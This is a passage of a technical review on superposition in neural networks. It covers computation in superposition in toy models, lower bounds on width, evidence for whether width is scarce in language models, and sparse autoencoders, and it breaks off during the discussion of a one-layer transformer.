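The upper bounds show that good codes exist, mostly by choosing directions at random. Training adjusts the directions to lower a loss, which does not necessarily produce a good code. In some toy models, the two approaches agree. For example, the critical width that Guo and colleagues estimated for the ReLU autoencoder has the same form as the compressed-sensing width, with k replaced by the average number of active features.

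Borobia and colleagues measured how much interference the best linear readout leaves, relative to the smallest possible average for a code of the same shape. Random directions came within 0.05% of this minimum, so a trained code that comes close has not necessarily learned anything special. They examined 40 released weight matrices, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from layers of a language model, and all were 0.6% to 20% above the minimum, further than random directions. It also took 4 to 40 fewer active features than in a random code to reach the point where, for at least one feature, no linear rule can guarantee recovery. When they trained sparse autoencoders on a randomly initialised copy of a model, the extra interference nearly disappeared, so it comes mainly from what the model had learned. This interference is not necessarily a flaw, because the minimum is calculated with equal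 weight on all features, and a network may do better by giving more room to those that matter most. The columns of a sparse autoencoder's decoder are also only estimates of the model's feature directions.

The same team trained 400 small networks to test the effect of the loss. Networks trained on squared error had 19 to 32 times the minimum interference, and no linear rule was guaranteed to recover every feature, even with the fewest features active. Networks trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, came within 0.02% of the minimum. In these networks, the number of features that could be active with recovery still guaranteed rose from about 4 to 10 as the layers widened to 400 units.

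## Computing more functions than there are neurons

Storing a feature means being able to recover its value later, but networks also have to compute new features from existing ones, which usually takes a nonlinear step. The ReLU autoencoder has a linear hidden layer and a separate ReLU at the output for every feature, so it has enough nonlinear units. In a layer that computes new features, the m hidden neurons have the ReLUs. Each neuron switches on at only one threshold of one weighted sum, so computing d separate ReLU functions exactly takes at least d neurons. Computation in superposition means approximating more nonlinear functions than there are neurons by sharing neurons among functions that are rarely needed together.

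### Absolute values from shared neurons

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each input feature. Active features take values between −1 and 1, and the network computes

h = ReLU(W₁x) and y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b).

Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), two neurons can compute the absolute value of one feature. With three features and six neurons, the trained network used this solution. The researchers then gave the network 100 features and 40 neurons, enough to compute only 20 absolute values exactly. Each neuron served one feature when the features were dense, but many served several when the features were sparse enough. Even then, the most important features tended to have dedicated neurons. A shared neuron often had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for others, so someone looking only at its strongest activations would think it responded to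 a single property.

In a smaller network, Elhage and colleagues traced how one neuron cancels the interference that another causes. The shared neuron computes

a = ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂),

and adds a/2 to the first output and 2a to the second. It handles positive values of x₁ and negative values of x₂. The unequal weights protect the first output, but a positive x₁ causes a large error in the second. Another neuron responds to positive x₁ and inhibits the second output. The table uses ReLU(x₁) for this neuron and an illustrative output weight of −5.

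| Input (x₁, x₂) | Correct output | Shared neuron | First output | Second output without inhibition | Second output with inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 2.5 | 1.25 | 5 | 0 |

In the second row, inhibition changes the sum from 4 to −1, which the output ReLU turns into zero. But the inhibition also makes the network miss the second feature in the third row, where both features are active. Two dedicated neurons could do both jobs without error, so this arrangement saves space only if the inhibiting neuron also does something else.

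A negative weight can correct errors caused by functions sharing neurons, but it can also be part of a function itself. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) gives the example of XOR, which no network can compute without negative weights. In a toy network, we can tell the two cases apart because we know how each output should depend on the inputs.

Elhage and colleagues could not use the loss to measure how much computation the sharing added, because making the features sparser also changes the task. Measuring the added computation requires a baseline from a network without sharing on the same data.

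### A hundred ReLUs and a hidden mixing term

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) describes a network built to test a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms. The network has 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1 but only 50 ReLU neurons, and it has to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each input xᵢ. A fixed matrix W_E embeds the inputs in a 1,000-dimensional space, using a random unit vector for each input. A residual connection carries the resulting vector around the neurons, which add their output to it. The transpose of W_E then maps the sum back to 100 outputs.

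Without sharing, the 50 neurons could compute 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignore the rest. The average of ReLU(x)² for an active feature is 1/6, and half the features are ignored, so the baseline error is half of that, or 0.0833 per active feature. The trained network had a lower error and treated all 100 features about equally. For an input of 1, it output about 1.6 instead of 2. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" because they suspected that the solution might not depend on sparsity the way computation in superposition should.

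Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection. The random directions are not exactly at right angles, so the connection returns W_EᵀW_E x instead of x. The neurons have to make up the difference between this and the target:

x + ReLU(x) − W_EᵀW_E x = ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − W_EᵀW_E.

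The matrix M adds a little of every other input to each target. In 1,000 dimensions, its off-diagonal entries are typically about 0.03 in size. A plain network trained on ReLU(x) + Mx reproduced the original results.

Bhagat and colleagues then varied M. With M = 0, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. With random matrices it did, and the loss fell as the typical size of their entries grew to about 0.03, then rose again. To test whether the mixing term only helped training find a good solution, they took a network trained with the term and continued training it on targets without it. The loss immediately returned to the baseline, so the advantage depended on the term itself.

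One weakness of the comparison is that 0.0833 is the correct baseline only for M = 0. Bhagat and colleagues did not work out how well 50 dedicated neurons could do on the mixed targets. Weights they built by hand from M alone beat 0.0833 but not the trained network, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained.

### Why squared error favours half the features

The result for M = 0 follows from Bourlard and Kamp's limit for networks with linear outputs. Whatever the 50 neurons compute, the outputs stay in a subspace of at most 50 dimensions, while the 100 targets ReLU(xᵢ) vary independently and by equal amounts. Each target has an average square of p/6 and a mean of p/4, where p is the probability that the feature is active. The average squared error per feature therefore cannot be lower than

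½(p/6 − p²/16).

The 50 dedicated neurons reach ½ × p/6. At p = 0.02, sharing neurons could improve on that by at most 0.75%.

A mixing term loosens this limit. It makes the targets vary more along some directions than others, so 50 dimensions can capture more than half of the variation. This fits Bhagat and colleagues' finding that the neurons' read and write directions lie mostly in the subspace spanned by the top 50 eigenvectors of M.

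The limit also depends on measuring error by squares. One error of 1 and four errors of ½ have the same sum of squares, but their fourth powers add up to 1 and ¼ respectively. A loss based on fourth powers should therefore penalize many small errors less than a few large ones.

### A binary code shared by a hundred functions

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, tested this change of loss. Heimersheim had also worked on both earlier papers. They removed the residual connection, so the target was exactly ReLU(x), and trained the network

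y′ = W_out ReLU(W_in x)

with 100 inputs, 50 neurons and p = 0.02. Under squared error, the network learned half the features and ignored the other half. Under the fourth power, it learned all 100 about equally well.

The standard deviation of the per-feature errors, divided by their mean, measures how unevenly the network treated the features. This ratio was 0.999 for squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for loss exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8. Under the fourth-power loss, dedicating neurons to half the features gave about 28 times the loss of the trained network. Adding a constant to the neglected outputs reduced this only to about 26 times.

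Each feature's error is computed only from inputs on which that feature is positive. The same limit applies to the trained network, so its squared error over all outputs and inputs can be at most 0.75% below that of 50 dedicated neurons. The network reduces the errors on active features but adds small false signals to inactive ones. Whether sharing neurons is better than the baseline therefore depends on how much those false signals matter.

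The input weights fall into two groups, around 0.34 and around −0.02. Each feature has large weights to between five and seven of the 50 neurons, which form its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. A positive input switches on the neurons in its codeword, while the ReLU removes the small negative signals at the others. The output weights closely match a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the matrix that comes closest to undoing them. Replacing the trained output weights with this matrix raised the loss by only 15%.

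Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether the choice of neurons identifies a feature. For every pair of features i and j with codewords of equal length, they took the activation values that feature i produced and placed them on the neurons of feature j's codeword. Output j was always the largest. The decoder therefore identifies a feature by which neurons are active, not by the exact pattern of values on them. The test uses one feature at a time, so it does not show how well the decoder separates features that are active together.

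Overlapping codewords cause interference when their features are active. The network limits the false signals in inactive outputs by shrinking every output, so when only one input is positive, its output is about 81% of the correct value.

Given the codewords, three numbers describe most of the network: one value for the large input weights, one for the small ones, and a scale for the pseudoinverse. A network built from the codewords and these three numbers had 1.13 times the loss of the trained network. The networks with designed codewords show that the choice of codewords mattered little as long as they had little overlap.

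| Codewords of five neurons each | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Random | 1.90 |
| Random, with overlaps reduced | 1.36 |
| Each neuron used equally often | 1.67 |
| Each neuron used equally often, with overlaps reduced | 1.12 |

The remaining gap comes from variation in the individual weights, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim only partly understand. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, but the weights vary almost as much when every neuron belongs to the same number. In a network ten times larger, the errors were again spread evenly over the features, but the researchers did not check whether that network used the same kind of code.

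### Every pairwise AND from random subsets

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed sparse binary codes of this kind for a different task. Its network receives d features that are either on or off, with at most k on at a time. For every pair of features, the network has to compute the AND (whether both are on) in a form that lets a linear readout recover each answer to within ε. A dedicated neuron can compute one AND as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), but covering every pair this way would take d(d − 1)/2 neurons.

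In the shared construction, each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it outputs zero unless at least two of those inputs are on. The readout for a pair of inputs averages the neurons that receive both.

Suppose 20 neurons read both A and B, and one of them also reads C. If only A and B are on, all 20 output 1 and the average is 1. If only A and C are on, 19 output 0 and one outputs 1, so the average is 0.05 instead of 0. If all three are on, the average is 1.05 instead of 1. The method works because few of the neurons that read A and B also read any given third input.

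In the proof, each neuron connects to each input with probability log²d/√m. About log⁴d neurons then connect to both inputs in any given pair, and only about log⁶d/√m connect to all three inputs in any given triple. The error from a third input is on the order of the ratio of these two numbers, log²d/√m, which shrinks as the layer gets wider. So for a fixed k and ε, the required width grows only as a power of log d, but the power is large. The proof sketch uses a width of order log⁸d/ε², and for 65,536 features log⁸d is already about 230 million (with natural logarithms), compared with 2.1 billion pairs.

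If the inputs are in superposition, the neurons also receive interference from the stored features. For this case, the single-layer theorem of Hänni and colleagues gives a width of order √d, while their summary gives d^(2/3), both ignoring powers of log d. In a deep network, errors would build up from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues place an error-correcting layer after each computing layer. A network with 2L layers can then carry out L steps of logic on almost all inputs for which only a few features are on at each step.

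A layer with random weights can also make every pairwise AND available to a linear readout. For a given pair, the readout adds the outputs of the neurons whose weights to the two inputs have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the others. The difference averages zero unless both inputs are on. Hänni and colleagues warn that a linear probe may therefore find "A and B" in a network that never uses it.

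### What the number of parameters allows

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, look for a limit on all such constructions. They consider a fixed architecture that can compute any task in a large family, depending on its parameters. One family consists of all the ways to reorder d on-off features. There are d! of these tasks, and each needs different parameters. Since B bits have 2^B possible settings,

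B ≥ log₂(d!) ≈ d log₂d − 1.44d.

If the network has L layers, each with m² weights of b bits, then

Lbm² ≥ log₂(d!).

With L and b fixed, m must be at least of order √(d log d). For example, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of 8-bit weights has about 134 million bits, so it can specify an arbitrary reordering of at most about 6.3 million features, however those bits are used. The same form of bound applies to lists of d pairwise ANDs chosen from all possible pairs. With a more careful argument, Adler and Shavit also prove the bound for networks that make errors on some inputs.

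If the number of active features is fixed, a layer can store d features with a width that grows as log d. Computing d chosen functions takes exponentially more neurons, with a width that grows roughly as √d. Shi and colleagues note that this gap applies to networks that can compute every task in a family. The network that computes all pairwise ANDs has only one task, so no bits are needed to choose it. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that an earlier version of that construction uses fewer neurons than their bound would allow, and point out that it keeps a separate output for every AND instead of storing the outputs in superposition.

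They also give a construction that comes close to the bound, computing d chosen ANDs without error in a fixed number of layers with about √d × log d neurons. The main technique assigns each output a small group of neurons, which overlaps with other groups, and sends the relevant inputs there. The number of neurons needed rises steeply with the number of active features. Allowing k active features adds a factor of order k2^k log d, and 2^k is about a million for k = 20.

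| Result | Sparsity | Depth | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairwise ANDs (Hänni and colleagues) | At most a fixed number k of active inputs | One layer | Every answer correct to within ε |
| Deep logic circuits (Hänni and colleagues) | Few active features at every step | Two layers per step | Small errors on nearly all inputs |
| Lower bound (Adler and Shavit) | Holds even with at most two active inputs | Fixed, for the bound on width | Fixed number of bits per parameter |
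| Construction for chosen ANDs (Adler and Shavit) | Fixed number of active inputs | Fixed | No errors, with a fixed average number of bits per parameter |

The assumptions about depth and precision matter because the lower bound is on the total number of parameter bits, so more layers or more precise weights would allow a narrower network.

Neither paper measures what a trained language model computes. Hänni and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them, and they say it is still open whether a large share of real features are sparse. Adler and Shavit's bound is an upper limit for arbitrary tasks, and a model may compute far fewer functions than its parameters allow. It may also compute many functions that follow a common rule, which take fewer bits to specify than unrelated ones. Training adds further uncertainty because a language model's loss is calculated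 from its predicted words and does not specify the exponent applied to errors inside a hidden layer. Hänni and colleagues cite indirect evidence from a real model. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, small changes to the activations often barely affect the output, which they regard as weak evidence of error correction.

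## Whether width is scarce in wide trained networks

In the toy models, features overlap because the experimenter gave the network more features than hidden units. A language model's layers have thousands of units and an unknown number of features, so overlapping directions or mixed neurons may have another cause. Width is scarce if a wider layer would lower the loss with everything else unchanged.

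### Loss against width in language models

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that scarce width helps explain why larger language models have lower loss. They begin with the ReLU autoencoder, using 10,240 features of different frequencies and 8 to 1,024 hidden units. Ordinary weight decay shrinks the feature directions, and the network drops the rarer features. Reversed weight decay pushes every direction towards length 1, so the network represents all the features.

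When the network drops features, its loss is proportional to their total frequency. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most frequent feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, and the network keeps the first m features. The loss then falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1). At α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13%.

When the network represents every feature, the loss comes from interference and grows with the squared overlaps between feature directions. In a network of width m, typical overlaps are about 1/√m, so the loss falls as 1/m and doubling the width halves it. The loss also fell as 1/m in Guo and colleagues' wider networks. The fitted exponents were between 0.89 and 1.01 for three very different distributions of feature frequency. The loss fell faster than 1/m only when a few features were far more frequent than the rest.

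To apply this to language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature. They examined only the output head, the final matrix, which has one vector per token. The model scores each token by multiplying its vector with the last hidden vector. Models in the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families have more than 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions (m). In all of them, every token vector had a clearly nonzero length. The average squared cosine between token vectors fell roughly as 1/m, although the data were too noisy for the researchers to fit a line.

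They then measured the models' losses on four text collections and fitted

L = C/m^a + L₀,

where all models share C and a, and each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection has its own constant L₀. The exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, which means that doubling the width removes about 47% of the part of the loss that depends on width. Published results for another family, Chinchilla, imply an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

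If tokens are the right features, this is evidence against a head that represents only the frequent ones. Token frequencies follow a power law with α close to 1, so dropping rare tokens would make the loss fall much more slowly. The evidence that hidden layers are too narrow is weaker. The head has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and 50,000 vectors in a few thousand dimensions must overlap however the model is trained. Even random directions in m dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/m. The features in the middle layers also need not be tokens.

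The wider models are also deeper. In the four families, the number of parameters grew as m^2.51, whereas widening a network of fixed depth gives about m², so depth grew roughly as √m. Liu and colleagues suggest that the loss from processing in the layers falls at about the same rate as the loss from the head, but a single fitted exponent cannot be used to separate the two. They also cite another theory that predicts a loss proportional to 1/m, in which many parameters do the same job and their errors average out. Above about 70 billion parameters, where designers have mostly added layers, they expect depth to limit performance more.

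### Mixed neurons in a layer with room to spare

The idea that networks are short of units comes largely from neurons that respond to unrelated things. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2013 finding by Szegedy and colleagues that single neurons in vision models seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. But rotating a code can make its neurons respond to several features without making any feature directions overlap. Some apparent mixtures may also come from how researchers label the inputs. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a neuron's seemingly unrelated inputs may share a word form. A neuron that detects the word "bank", for example, would seem to respond to both rivers and finance.

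Lecomte and colleagues (2023), in *Incidental polysemanticity*, show that training can put two features on one neuron even when each could have its own. They trained an autoencoder with tied weights, a ReLU output, no biases and at least as many hidden units as features. The inputs were one-hot, so no two features were ever active together. The loss included an L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the absolute activations.

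For one feature, the reconstruction error pushes each weight up in proportion to its size, while the penalty pushes every weight down by the same amount. Leaving out interference and a constant factor, a weight grows if it exceeds

λ/(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²).

Suppose λ = 0.1 and a feature has weights of 0.75 and 0.5 to two neurons. Its squared length is 0.81, so the threshold is 0.53, and the larger weight grows while the smaller one shrinks. As the feature's length approaches 1, the threshold rises and eliminates more weights until only one is left. Small differences in the random starting weights can therefore determine which neuron represents the feature.

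Two features have a 1/m chance of starting with their largest weights on the same neuron. If these weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one of them has to move to another neuron. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the interference and both features stay. There are about d²/2 pairs of features, and about half the collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of shared neurons is

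d²/2 × 1/m × ½ = d²/(4m).

For 256 features, the formula gives 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096. The trained networks matched it closely across this range. In the 256-unit layer, 64 neurons are shared and another 64 represent no feature. The expected number of shared neurons falls below one only when the layer has more than 16,384 units. This sharing is polysemanticity without superposition, because the layer never stores more features than it has dimensions.

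*What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a later paper by the same group, reports that noise in the network can also cause this kind of sharing. As with the penalty, the random starting weights assign several features to one neuron by chance, and training strengthens the overlap.

A reader of the original report objected that the result probably depends on features never appearing together. If two features on one neuron are active at once, their opposite signs cancel, which favors separating them during training. Lecomte and colleagues replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that experiments should vary how often they do. Language models are also seldom trained with an L1 penalty on their activations. The experiment shows that mixed neurons do not prove that width is scarce, but it does not show how many mixed neurons in language models arose by chance.

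*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found that networks whose hidden biases started out negative on average had about as few mixed neurons as the best network trained with an L1 penalty, and reached a comparable or lower loss. The task therefore did not require the mixing that this initialization removed.

### Overlap left by short training

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained the ReLU autoencoder with 20 equally important features and 20 hidden units, so every feature could have its own dimension. He counted a feature as superposed if its dimensionality was between 0.1 and 0.9. After 1,500 training steps, about 8% of features counted as superposed when each was active on 5% of inputs, and about 82% did when each was active on 1%. After 8,000 steps, none did, and the loss was close to zero.

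The features start with random directions, which overlap. A rare feature appears in few training examples, so training takes longer to separate its direction from the others. The same problem could affect rare features in a language model, even in a layer with enough room for them. Unlike the shared neurons in Lecomte and colleagues' experiment, this overlap disappears with more training.

Low dimensionality can also make represented features look absent. When Bal put 160 features, each active on 1% of inputs, into 20 dimensions, every feature had a dimensionality of about 0.08, low enough for his classification to flag all 160 as possibly dropped. But their directions had an average squared length of 1.4, and the network reconstructed them with low error. Their dimensionality was low because each feature overlapped slightly with many others.

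### Counting effective features

Feature dimensionality requires known feature directions. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, instead estimate the number of features from the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Let qᵢ be latent i's share of the total activation over many inputs. The number of effective features is

F = e^H, where H = −(the sum of qᵢ ln qᵢ over all latents).

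If four latents have equal shares, F is 4. If one has 70% of the activation and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. They divide F by the number of neurons and interpret a ratio above 1 as superposition.

In toy models, the ratio had a correlation of 0.94 with the known amount of superposition. In networks trained on algorithmic tasks, it stayed at or below about 1. It fell with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. These results suggest that F can track changes in a code, but its absolute value is harder to interpret.

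Bereska and colleagues describe F as the minimum number of neurons needed to encode the features without interference, but this does not follow from the entropy formula. The four unequal features above have an F of 2.6, so a layer of three neurons would have a ratio of 0.85. But if the features vary independently, three dimensions cannot provide interference-free linear readouts for all four. The ratio can also be too high. Suppose m perpendicular features in a layer of m neurons take both positive and negative values. A sparse autoencoder with ReLU latents could use one latent for each sign. If it used all the latents equally, the ratio would be 2, even though the layer has no superposition. The count also depends on whether the latents correspond to the network's features at all.

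Bereska and colleagues used the ratio to test whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes chosen to cause mistakes. If interference lets such changes affect the output, adversarial training, which includes these altered inputs in the training data, should reduce superposition. The experiments covered image classifiers ranging from simple networks to ResNet-18. When the task was simple and the network had ample capacity, adversarial training could increase the number of effective features while making the network more robust. On harder tasks or in smaller networks, the number of effective features fell.

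They call these two cases abundance and scarcity. The increase suggests that some of the original networks had room for more features, and it counts against the idea that robustness always requires less superposition. But F also changes when training makes the latents' shares more or less equal, so a fall in F does not by itself show that the layer was too narrow.

### A width formula tested by distillation

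Distillation trains one network, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, propose a formula for how wide a student must be to represent the teacher's features. If each feature is active with probability p, they estimate that a layer can store

1/(p ln(1/p))

features per dimension. A student therefore needs a width of d × p ln(1/p) to store d features. With E = dp features active on average, this equals E ln(d/E), which has the same form as the compressed-sensing width with the constant set to 1. If the student is narrower, the formula assumes that it keeps the most important features and loses the rest. The predicted loss is the total importance of the lost features, weighted by their average squared values.

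Sarkar and Deka tested the formula on ReLU autoencoders with 10 to 40 features and 1 to 10 hidden units. Across 140 measurements, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.93, but the average percentage error was 93.9%. A high correlation does not require accurate values, since predictions of 2, 4 and 6 for losses of 1, 2 and 3 correlate perfectly but are all 100% too high. The abstract gives a median accuracy above 93%, which could be compatible with the average error if the percentage errors on a few very small losses dominate the average. But Sarkar and Deka also say that the formula systematically overestimates the loss. This conflicts with their theorem, which presents the formula as a lower bound on the loss.

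The formula also fails for dense features. It gives at least 2.7 features per dimension for any p, and the number grows without limit as p approaches 1. Treating each feature as either kept or lost is also a simplification, since in the quadratic network of Scherlis and colleagues a feature's capacity rises smoothly with its importance.

For a test on a language model, Sarkar and Deka used Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions. They trained sparse autoencoders at three layers. At layer 12, about 28,665 latents were in use and 218 were active at a time, which gives a required width of

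218.3 × ln(28,665/218.3) ≈ 1,065.

The paper concludes that the teacher is slightly too narrow to store its features without overlap. But a layer with more features than dimensions cannot avoid overlap at any sparsity, and the estimated required width of 1,065 is only 4% above the actual width. Using a constant of 0.9 instead of 1 would lower the estimate to 958, below the actual width. The estimate also depends heavily on the number of active latents. For layer 8, the paper reports about 7,400 in its text but 235 in its table, which imply required widths of about 10,600 and 1,147 respectively.

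Sarkar and Deka then trained five students of different widths, each as deep as the teacher. The formula's predictions were far below the observed losses, so they multiplied the predictions by 8.97 and added a baseline that does not depend on width. This fit had an R² of 0.993 and a baseline of 0.623, close to the 0.586 measured in the widest student. They also fitted a power law, 11.6/m^0.47 + 0.13, which had an R² of 0.998. The table compares how much of the loss each approach attributes to width.

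| Student width | Observed loss | Part due to width, scaled formula | Part due to width, power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.320 | 0.713 | 1.19 |
| 256 | 1.008 | 0.359 | 0.86 |
| 512 | 0.733 | 0.100 | 0.62 |
| 768 | 0.652 | 0.014 | 0.51 |
| 1,024 | 0.586 | 0.001 | 0.45 |

The scaled formula and the power law both fit the five observed losses well, but they predict different effects from adding width. At 1,024 dimensions, width accounts for almost none of the remaining loss under the scaled formula, but about three quarters of it under the power law. Five data points are too few to determine which is right.

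The widest student has the same width, depth and vocabulary as the teacher, so with the teacher's weights it would have a loss of zero. Its loss of 0.586 must therefore come from training rather than a lack of width, although Sarkar and Deka attribute it to the architecture. Longer training also lowered the narrowest student's loss by another 2.8%, so that loss had not completely levelled off after the standard 30,000 steps.

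The formula predicts that the narrowest student loses 88% of the teacher's features. Yet linear probes for six broad properties, such as whether a text is in French or about law, were almost as accurate on this student as on the teacher, with an average change of 1.27 percentage points. Sarkar and Deka suggest that the student lost many fine-grained features but kept enough to identify broad topics. Their probes did not test whether the student had lost the particular features that the formula predicts it would lose.

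### Separating scarcity from accident

The three explanations for overlapping features or mixed neurons make different predictions when researchers change one part of training at a time.

| Change | Width is scarce | Features share neurons by chance | Training was too short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train longer at the same width | Overlap remains | Sharing remains | Overlap disappears and the loss falls |
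| Widen the layer and train fully | Loss falls | Loss hardly changes and shared neurons become rarer | Loss hardly changes |
| Change the starting weights or biases | Removing overlap raises the loss | Some starts reduce sharing without raising the loss | Overlap disappears with enough training from any start |

To test width alone, researchers would have to keep depth and data fixed and train every network until its loss stopped falling. Liu and colleagues compared models whose depth changed with their width. Sarkar and Deka kept depth fixed, but their widest student was still far from the loss its architecture allows. Comparing networks that differ only in their random starting weights may not show whether width is scarce either, because features of equal importance can form different pairs in each run even when it is.

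Counting features directly would provide separate evidence. Shi and colleagues define the packing degree as the number of features that a readout can recover per dimension, for a given type of readout, distribution of features and permitted error. A packing degree above 1 establishes superposition, which can't be inferred from mixed neurons alone. But a network can have a packing degree above 1 without width being scarce. Very sparse features can share a dimension, as opposite pairs do in the toy model, and giving each feature its own unit would then barely lower the loss.

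Distillation could test whether width is scarce, one feature at a time. If width is the limit, fully trained student networks should lose the least important features first as they get narrower, and recover them in the reverse order as they get wider. Sarkar and Deka propose checking individual sparse-autoencoder features for this pattern.

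## Sparse autoencoders applied to a one-layer transformer

Researchers need to know which directions to read before they can count the features that a readout recovers. In a trained network, they have to estimate both the directions and the feature values from activation vectors alone. Principal component analysis finds at most m directions in a layer of width m, which is too few if the layer represents more than m features in superposition. A sparse autoencoder can look for more than m directions by assuming that only a few features are active on each input.

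### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

The method goes back to research on vision. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, described a patch of a natural image as a weighted sum of patterns,

image = a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + a₃φ₃ + …,

and searched for patterns φᵢ that could describe each patch with few nonzero coefficients aᵢ. This is called sparse coding. It minimises the squared error of the sum plus a penalty on the coefficients, in two alternating steps. One step finds the best coefficients for each patch with the patterns held fixed, and the other adjusts the patterns to reduce the remaining error. The resulting patterns were small, oriented and limited to a narrow range of spatial scales, like the stimuli that drive simple cells in the visual cortex.

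*Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) examines codes with more patterns than the input has dimensions. Many lists of coefficients can then produce the same image, and a sparsity penalty selects one of them, as in basis pursuit.

In a 2015 experiment reviewed by Klindt and colleagues, Faruqui and colleagues applied sparse coding to word embeddings and used a word-intrusion test, in which people try to spot the one word in a list that doesn't belong. If a unit represents a recognisable property, the words that activate it most should have something in common, so an outsider should stand out. People found the outsider 57% of the time for the original embedding dimensions and 71% for the sparse code.

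*Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from the AI safety company Conjecture, tested a simpler method on artificial activations. Conjecture generated the activations as sparse sums of known random directions (the features), with twice as many features as dimensions, and trained a sparse autoencoder on them. With a suitable sparsity penalty, the autoencoder's latents recovered nearly all the features, even with up to eight times as many latents as features. When the penalty was too weak, the autoencoder reconstructed the activations with low error but learned the wrong directions. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder has found the features.

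### One activation vector, step by step

Let h be an activation vector of the layer under study. In the standard design, the encoder computes the latents' activations z, and the decoder turns them into a reconstruction ĥ:

z = ReLU(U(h − c) + b) and ĥ = Vz + c.

U and V are weight matrices, and b and c are biases. Column i of V has length 1 and is the direction that latent i adds to the reconstruction. These directions together are called the dictionary. Training minimises the average of

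‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …).

The second term is an L1 penalty on the activations, which are never negative. A sparse autoencoder has the two halves of the toy model in reverse order. Its encoder has the same form as the toy model's ReLU readout, apart from the extra bias, and its decoder has the same form as the toy model's map from features to hidden code.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, the sparse autoencoder has three latents, and both biases are zero. The table shows the computation for the activation vector h = (5, 4).

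| Latent | Encoder weights | Weighted sum | Activation | Decoder direction | Contribution to ĥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.75) | 2 | 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1.25) | 5 | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | (3, 4) |
| 3 | (−0.8, −0.6) | −6.4 | 0 | (−0.8, −0.6) | (0, 0) |

The contributions add up to (5, 4), so the reconstruction is exact. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. The activations (3.4, 8, 4) would also reconstruct h exactly, but their penalty would be 1.54, so the L1 term favours the solution with two active latents.

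The first two decoder directions overlap, and the corresponding encoder weights differ from them in a way that cancels the interference. If the encoder reused the decoder directions, the first two sums would be 5 and 6.2, and the reconstruction would be about (8.7, 5.0). In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) also found that, after training, latents with similar decoder directions had encoder weights that pointed further apart than those directions. In a replication by Neel Nanda, the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder weights was only 0.5.

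The L1 penalty also makes active latents too small. If a single latent has to account for a length a along its direction, the loss (a − z)² + λz is lowest at

z = a − λ/2.

With λ = 0.1, every such activation is 0.05 too low, and any contribution shorter than 0.05 disappears. A larger λ makes the code sparser but increases this shrinkage.

TopK sparsity replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps the k largest weighted sums and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the example gives (2, 5, 0), and no penalty shrinks these values. With k = 1, only the 5 remains, and the reconstruction is missing (2, 0). The L1 version can use more latents for a complicated input than for a simple one, whereas TopK allows the same number for both.

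### A language model with 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained a one-layer transformer on 100 billion tokens of text. Its attention block moves information between tokens, and its 512 ReLU neurons then process each token separately. The team chose such a small model partly because its neurons affect the predicted next token almost linearly, which makes it easy to calculate how each latent affects the output.

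"Towards Monosemanticity" describes an earlier attempt to train models that would not need decomposing, by allowing so few neurons to be active at once that superposition was impossible. The neurons still responded to unrelated things, because this can lower a model's loss even when features never occur together. Suppose four equally common features never occur together, each predicts a different next token, and the model has one on-off neuron. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model can predict the next token with certainty for that feature but has to guess among three tokens for the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it responds to two features, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is only ln 2, or 0.69.

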